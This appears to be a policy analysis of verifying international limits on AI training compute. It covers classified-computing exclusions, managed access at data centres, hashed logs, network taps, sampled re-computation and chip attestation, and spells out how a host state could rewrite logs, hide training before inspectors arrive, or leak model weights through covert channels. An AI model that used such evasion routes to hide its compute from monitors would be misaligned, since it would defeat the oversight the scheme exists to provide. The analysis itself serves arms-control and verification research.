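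Amazon's planned government capacity is much larger, at 1.3 gigawatts. If each chip needed two kilowatts, including cooling, that could power 650,000 chips. Even if only a tenth of them served classified customers, they could do two $10^{26}$ runs at once. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in 2025 and could have finished one run of that size in about two weeks.

A $10^{24}$ FLOP training run would fit almost anywhere. Two racks of Nvidia's newer chips would be enough, and they would fit in one room. Each rack holds 72 chips, and each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A run of that size is still not trivial. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released in late 2024, took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

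### How draft agreements treat military computing

The most detailed draft AI agreement so far makes no exception for military sites in its rules on training and chips. Scher and his co-authors wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft would ban new training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval for training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

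A government that wanted a carve-out would have to get it from the agreement's technical body. The body's director-general could allow larger training runs for purposes judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The United States and China, the first two members of the governing council, could each veto the decision. Under Article 1.b, the inspected state alone decides what to exclude, but under this agreement its main rival could block the exclusion.

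The draft relies on managed access to protect sensitive data, including classified information and trade secrets, once inspectors are inside. The technical body's staff would read training data only under supervision, with their access logged and copying restricted, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. The United States would probably want an exclusion instead.

If an American intelligence agency used sixteen H100s to adapt an existing model to its archive of intercepted phone calls, it would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about 18 days. To train past that threshold, the agency would have to show its training data to the technical body's staff and get written approval from a Chinese inspector on site. No American administration is likely to accept that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement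 does not exist.

They also have good reasons for not simply accepting the chips that governments volunteer for monitoring. They argue that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. Their draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is meant to create superintelligence. Under the nuclear agreement, by contrast, an American activity missing from the declaration does not even count as an inconsistency.

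The governing council's voting rules could also protect secret sites. The council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by keeping the accused state out of the vote.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act excludes military computing entirely. That exclusion is easier to defend because the Act regulates products sold or used in Europe and is not mainly meant to reassure a military rival.

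### The politics in Washington

The Trump administration treats advanced AI as a security matter at home but rejects international control of it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A day earlier, Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. The administration has not supported even the Council of Europe's AI convention, which involves no inspections, and Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely while Trump is president.

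Kratsios objected to international bodies, so his statement may leave room for a deal between two governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body, but the agreement would still depend on that body.

Much of the pressure for limits now comes from the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

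In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

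Evaluators inside American companies could tell the US government what those companies are training, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust their reports. An international limit would need verification that both governments trusted, and one of China's first questions would be about the Pentagon's classified computing.

### The price of American entry

The best evidence for an exclusion comes from the nuclear record. The Senate approved the Additional Protocol unanimously after the administration promised to make full use of its national security exclusion, Article 1.b, while the more intrusive chemical treaty passed only after a long fight. A limit on AI training would be harder to get through the Senate than either, because the inspectors would include people chosen by America's main military rival. If the only possible agreement is one with an exclusion, it could still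 restrain the large commercial training runs that have produced most of the progress in AI, even with some classified computing left uninspected.

A small exclusion would also do little to weaken a high limit on training compute. If the United States excluded 1,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, they would take almost eight years to complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run. Intelligence agencies could still use the chips to adapt existing models to secret data and run those models for analysts.

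Opponents can answer that nothing in Article 1.b limits how much a government may exclude. This did little harm in the nuclear agreement, because inspectors had almost nothing to find. But a limit on AI training would bind both countries equally, and a country could use every chip in an excluded data centre for a forbidden training run without inspectors having any right to ask about it.

Good inspections elsewhere would not make up for this, because a government planning to cheat can choose where to do it. Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run at an open commercial site, while foreign intelligence had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting one at an excluded site. The government would use the excluded site, so the chance of catching it would be 20 per cent, however many open sites the inspectors visited. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that could easily be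 too little monitoring to make cheating unattractive.

China would claim the same right. The Chinese government could exclude a company's data centre because the army used the company's models, and American officials could not demand an explanation after refusing to give one themselves. American intelligence might notice a building with tens of thousands of chips by its size and power supply. But once the agreement allowed either side to exclude such buildings, refusing entry would no longer be evidence of a violation. The United States would then know about a suspicious site but have no agreed way to resolve the suspicion.

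Accepting the uncapped version to secure American entry would therefore be unreasonable, even from a purely American point of view. The United States would keep its own secrets but lose most of its assurance about China, which would be its main reason for signing.

### Limiting the exclusion

A limit on excluded computing would deal with this most directly. It would have to apply to the country's total, since a government could link several small excluded sites into one large one. It would also have to count computing power instead of chips, because one new chip can replace several old ones.

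Under a ban on training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, the ceiling on excluded hardware would have to be below about 7,900 H100s to prevent a government from completing a forbidden run within a year. A ceiling of 1,000 would leave a wide margin. Under the $10^{24}$ ban that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, the ceiling would have to be below about 80 H100s, which is less than half the computing power of one modern rack. American agencies would almost certainly reject a ceiling that low. A security exclusion is therefore compatible with a high limit on training but probably not with a very low one.

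Even the higher ceiling of 1,000 chips would be difficult for the United States to accept. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons, alone has more than 40 times the computing power that ceiling would allow. The United States would have to accept some monitoring of El Capitan or negotiate a separate way to show that the machine was not training AI. A still higher ceiling could avoid that choice but might allow enough computing power for a prohibited training run.

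The ceiling would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need about $1.2\times10^{24}$, and 1,000 excluded chips could train it in about five weeks. The agreement would have to lower both the ban's threshold and the ceiling as methods improved, or restrict research as well, as their draft does.

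Declaring excluded sites without opening them to inspectors would help to police a ceiling. Each government would list the location of every site and the number and type of chips there, and the other side could compare the list with chip sales, satellite images and power use. Under the institute's draft, governments must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors may watch the transfer. A similar rule would let inspectors count the chips being moved into excluded sites.

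Such a list would not show what the chips were doing. That would hardly matter if the total stayed under a sound ceiling, since the chips could not complete a forbidden run soon enough. Without a ceiling, China would learn from the list only which American buildings might be breaking the agreement. The list would also give a rival the addresses of important military computers, although a government would struggle to hide the largest ones anyway. Small sites are a bigger problem, because two undeclared racks would be easy to conceal and a site meant to be secret might have real military value.

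Reviewing each exclusion on its merits, as some people would prefer, requires someone to judge whether it is necessary. The Council of Europe's parliamentarians wanted something like this review when they proposed the words "necessary to protect". European governments answer to the European Court of Human Rights, but no court has similar authority over the United States and China. Each of those two governments would decide for itself what was necessary, so the stricter wording might change very little.

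A joint commission could review exclusion claims, but the reviewers would have to learn something about the work to judge them, which the exclusion is meant to prevent. Giving China a veto would make the test stricter but lose American support. Review by Congress would be easier for the United States to accept, though it would not reassure China. Congress already gets advance notice of changes to the IAEA declaration, and a similar rule could stop an agency from excluding a data centre merely to avoid paperwork.

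Reviewers would have an easier task if they judged the size of an exclusion instead of its purpose. A government could exclude anything up to a size limit without explanation, and would need the other side's consent only to exceed that limit. For anything larger, it could keep the work secret by restricting inspectors' access, provided that they could still tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model.

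## Managed access at an AI data centre

Inspectors working under managed access could easily count the chips at a data centre. Finding out what the chips did last month would be much harder, because computing leaves no residue and the host controls the records. Several research groups published designs to solve this problem in 2025 and 2026, but the most important parts have only been proposed or tested on a small scale.

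### What inspectors would need to find out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared work is what the host claims, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. Visiting a known site can help with both tasks, except for finding work at hidden data centres.

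The number and type of chips set an upper limit on how much training a site could have done. *Summary*, a 2026 overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that chips working on one large training run must exchange data very quickly. The connections therefore matter too, because halls without fast links between them are hard to combine. Inspectors would also need evidence of how the chips were used, since the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers.

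Each check can reveal more than the answer to the treaty question.

| Check | What inspectors could establish | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most computing the site could have done | How much computing the government could call on in a crisis |
| Tracing cables | Whether separate halls could work on one run | Where the bottlenecks are, and how the company builds its clusters |
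| Measuring power and network traffic | Whether the activity looks like training | When the company runs experiments, and how often equipment fails |
| Reading logs | Which programs ran, and when | Training methods, customers' names and military jobs |
| Re-running some of the work | Whether the logs are true | Model weights, training data and customers' conversations |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Someone who steals weights needs only a data centre to use them, while a chemical inspector who learns a manufacturing process still has to build a plant to use it.

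### Inspecting a mixed data centre

Suppose an American company runs a data centre with 40,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, in 20 halls of 2,000. Sixteen halls do commercial work and four do classified work for the government. China suspects that a training run at the site exceeded the agreement's limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP and requests a challenge inspection. The agreement copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, including the slower timetable for undeclared sites.

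The American government learns which site is under suspicion 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can keep them out of the data halls for 108 hours after they arrive. It could not easily remove the chips in that time, because they would fill about 5,000 servers, inspectors would be watching the exits for most of the period, and the empty racks would be hard to explain.

Files, by contrast, could be removed or altered before inspectors gained access. A large model might take up one terabyte, which a single 100-gigabit link can carry in 80 seconds. It would also fit on a pocket-sized drive, and the chemical rules do not let inspectors search people leaving on foot. Staff could rewrite the logs just as quickly. The site could also keep training. At 40 per cent utilisation it can do nearly $7\times10^{24}$ operations in 120 hours, so a forbidden run that was 93 per cent complete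 when the notice arrived could finish before the inspectors got in. The convention's faster timetable for declared sites would leave less time for training, but still far more than staff would need to alter files.

The physical part of the inspection would go better. According to MIRI's overview, inspectors could start counting chips and checking them for tampering almost immediately, with current technology. Covering screens would protect secrets while barely hindering the inspection, because inspectors could learn very little about months of computing from a glimpse of a screen. Logging off computers, another measure on the chemical list, hides business data at a chemical plant while leaving the chemistry open to inspection. It would not work at a data centre, where the computers are what inspectors have come to check.

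Random selection would work better for halls at a data centre than for buildings at a chemical site. To finish a $10^{26}$ run in 90 days, the company would need about 32,000 chips, or 16 of the 20 halls, so inspectors who picked any five would be certain to enter at least one that took part. If the company used only four halls and took a year, the chance would fall to 72 per cent. Inspectors would still have difficulty recognising a hall that took part, because chips that trained a forbidden model in the spring look the same in the autumn as chips that answered customers' questions. Traces of sarin, by contrast, can survive at a chemical site for years.

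If the government kept its four halls out of the draw, this check would miss any forbidden run there. Under managed access, escorted inspectors could instead count the chips from the doorway and confirm that no fast cables connected these halls to the others. The 8,000 chips would need about a year for a $10^{26}$ run. If the government could show that the halls had opened only six months earlier, inspectors would know that the chips could have completed only about half of such a run, without learning anything about the classified work. That would satisfy the duty to offer other proof. Once the halls had been open for a year, however, inspectors would need to know how the government had used the chips.

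### Records that the host cannot change later

One remedy is for the data centre to keep its logs but send the other country a hash of each one as soon as it is written, before anyone requests an inspection. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, so the other country could later check whether a log had been altered, but it could not reconstruct the log from the hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, compares this to a private blockchain, in which the host commits to every entry in order and can later reveal one without revealing the rest.

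In the example, Chinese inspectors would arrive with hashes of the logs made before the notice, so the host could not use the 120 hours to rewrite its logs undetected. Hashing is routine technology, and the hashes disclose almost nothing about the work, although Daley warns that a regular series of narrow compliance reports could still expose the rhythm of a company's experiments. The main weakness is that a hash can show only that a log has not changed since it was hashed. The log may already have been false or left out some of the work.

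Network monitoring would give inspectors a record that does not depend on the host's honesty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting devices called taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting country, while the host stores the traffic itself. The inspecting country can later pick any of the hashes, and the host must show that its declared work explains the corresponding traffic.

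Neither country would trust a processor made by the other, so the design does not depend on such trust. A passive splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the host a copy of everything the taps send out, so the host can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Another component overwrites spare fields in the traffic and releases the traffic on a fixed schedule, because spare fields and timing can both carry hidden messages. Both countries supply random numbers for the overwriting. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them.

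Inspectors could check a sample of records, as they did with missiles under New START. If the host misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however large the data centre was.

Cankaya and colleagues have so far run the design only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, or roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would not detect forbidden work whose results stayed inside the building, and a host could still hide some information in a model's answers. They estimate that, in the worst case, a host could smuggle out a large model this way within days. Inspectors could prevent most of this leakage if they could reproduce the answers exactly.

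Power meters might help to detect work that stays inside the data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which reports measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, finds that power readings alone are too imprecise to rule out undeclared computing. Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work on their own hardware to measure how much power it should have used.

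### Re-running a sample of the work

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI draft by Cankaya, describes how inspectors could test the records without reading them. The tests would run in a sealed room inside the host's data centre, so that confidential data never left the site, even encrypted. The host, the inspecting country and a third party would each supply a small computer cluster for the room.

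1. The inspecting country picks hashes at random.
2. The host feeds in the matching data and a description of the work.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
4. Software on each cluster judges whether the work was allowed.
5. If the clusters agree, the verdict leaves the room and both countries see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

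If every check passed, the inspecting country would learn only which hashes the clusters had checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on analysing samples work similarly.

Sampling would be very effective at detecting a large training run. The 40,000 chips in the example could do about $5\times10^{26}$ operations in a year, so a $10^{26}$ run would use a fifth of the site's annual capacity. If it made up the same share of the records, 20 random checks would have about a 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one record from it. A $10^{24}$ run would be only 0.2 per cent of the year's work, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks for a 95 per cent chance. Both numbers of checks are small compared with the millions of jobs a data centre handles. Making sure that the records are complete is much harder than checking them.

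Repeating a calculation can give a slightly different result, because chips round their numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. A cheat could therefore blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also Cankaya's work, predicted the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip running unmodified software. Each check then gives a pass or fail, provided the host records a few details, such as how many requests the chip was handling at once.

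That test involved running a small trained model rather than training one. Such a test could still help enforce a ban on training, but only indirectly. If inspectors could attribute nearly all of a site's capacity to ordinary customer work, too little would be left for a forbidden training run.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the technique that inspired the neutron test for warheads, might one day replace the sealed room, because no other country's machines would have to handle the host's data. But the proofs are slow. Cankaya cites a test in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights on roughly 1,500 words of text. The same chip would normally finish the calculation itself in about a second. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would take one chip 28 days, which is manageable, but the leading models are far larger.

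*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes checking at a neutral data centre that the countries build and guard together. One building is easier to guard than a sealed room at every site, but companies would have to send their most valuable data there, protected only by encryption. In Cankaya's sealed rooms, the inspecting country's machines would handle model weights and customer data, and he concedes that a leak of even a few bits could matter. American intelligence agencies would probably object to either arrangement for classified work.

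### Chips that report on their own work

Chips could also provide evidence through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it has run, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A foreign government could check the signature without entering the building. The statement might include only the fact that a training run stayed below the limit, which would show whether the run complied with the treaty and disclose very little else.

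Nvidia's H100 already has features of this kind, which cloud customers use to protect their data from the company running the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the H100 the most relevant chip available but finds that attestation still needs research before governments could rely on it to verify a treaty. Commercial security is not designed for cases where the chip's owner is a government with its own laboratories. MIRI's overview warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key and use it to falsely report a chip's location, and a host with the key could presumably falsify other statements too.

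The inspecting country would also have to trust the manufacturer, so China would be relying on Nvidia and the United States on Huawei. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect new chip features to take several years to spread through the world's AI hardware, while devices outside the chips, such as taps, might take only several months of focused work. The nuclear record supports their caution about chips. Cankaya writes that arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, including the information barriers for warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

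### Separating the answer from the secret

All these designs are meant to release only the answer to the compliance question. Daley calls this filterability. He wants the host to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not see.

Early tests of limiting verification to narrow answers are encouraging. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers only true-or-false questions about them. The auditor correctly distinguished compliant from non-compliant software, and its designers calculate that one session could leak at most about 80 bits. Daley cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He cautions that these results do not show that filterability would hold across a whole agreement against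 a hostile state.

Eighty bits is about ten characters of text, but even a leak that small could do damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information escapes does not limit the harm, because the leak may consist of the few facts that matter most. For example, China could learn from a single bit whether a particular hall ran workloads for an intelligence agency.

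An agreement's own rules can also prevent filtering. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. China would therefore receive an inspector's notes on the four government halls, so the United States would have to keep the inspector from seeing any secret it wanted to protect.

Daley argues more broadly that limits on access and demands for certainty reinforce each other. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A government that feared spying would restrict the data it provided. This would leave more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country would use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof would require more access, which would renew the fear of spying.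 Better AI would make that fear worse, because a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with stronger systems.

The biological weapons talks largely followed this pattern. But the cycle can stop, as it did in the missile talks of the 1980s, when the United States asked for less access because it faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors at American sites. Reciprocal inspection limits how much access each side demands, at least when both have similar secrets to lose.

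Daley expects only to slow the cycle, not to break it. He wants specialists to test monitoring systems before governments settle their positions, and to measure both what the systems detect and what they leak. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

### How far the optimists disagree

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, although they start from difficult assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres, that training methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. They still conclude that rules on data-centre computing, which can't be verified today, could become verifiable with five years of serious effort. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, repeats the argument that new tools could make agreements credible without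 forcing governments or companies to reveal their secrets.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by combining six imperfect, largely independent layers of verification, from chip features and network taps to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems.

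These forecasts conflict with Daley's warning less than they appear to, because Harack and colleagues estimate what years of well-funded work could achieve, while Daley says that nobody has yet shown it can succeed against a hostile state. The published tests support Daley about the present, since they involve small models, limited tasks and simulated equipment, but they are little guide to what five years of serious effort would produce.

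Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, which governments could start doing now. If the American government moved its four classified halls to a separate building, inspectors could examine the other 16 with far less risk to its secrets. They would still need a way to verify what happens in the separate building.

Equipment at known sites cannot find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of Cankaya's draft, a critic objected that both countries would first need a trustworthy way of tracking chips. Cankaya agreed and called the problem more political than technical.

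If the technology matured, governments would find it harder to justify keeping inspectors out. An online essay makes this point in its title, *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*. But refusal would amount to a confession only if the host believed that the risks had gone, and a security agency could refuse in good faith because it suspected an undiscovered flaw in the equipment.

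### Inspections that start automatically

A challenge inspection also needs a government to request it, and none is known to have requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI organisation that would inspect automatically when it detected an unusual pattern of computing, so no government would have to accuse another. The organisation would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Among the 99 verification mechanisms the researchers counted in 33 treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did.

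They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would also ease the fear of an inconclusive result, because no accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. New START's yearly inspection quota had the same advantage. A follow-up from the same Uppsala centre (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026) counts automatic triggering among six measures of how intensive a treaty's verification is, alongside the depth of inspectors' access.

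The trigger for a visit would be hard to set. If the network watched 500 data centres and each produced a false alarm once every two years, inspectors would make 250 needless visits a year, each of which could expose secrets. Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating or a fault. He wants countries to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing a little more, until they can tell which it was. Inspectors could then respond to an alarm by first asking to check some of the hashed records, and visit only if the records did not explain it.

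Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect difficulty finding staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also need constant revision, because AI changes substantially every six to 24 months. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues took part in the same research event in April 2026. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, proposes starting with government oversight of AI laboratories and building international institutions more gradually. Government oversight would train inspectors but do little to reassure a rival state.

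The four government halls would be the most awkward place for an automatic trigger. If they had no monitoring equipment, they would never set off an alarm, and a government could use them for a forbidden run. But if they were monitored, a surge of classified work during a military crisis could trigger a foreign inspection when the government had the most to hide.
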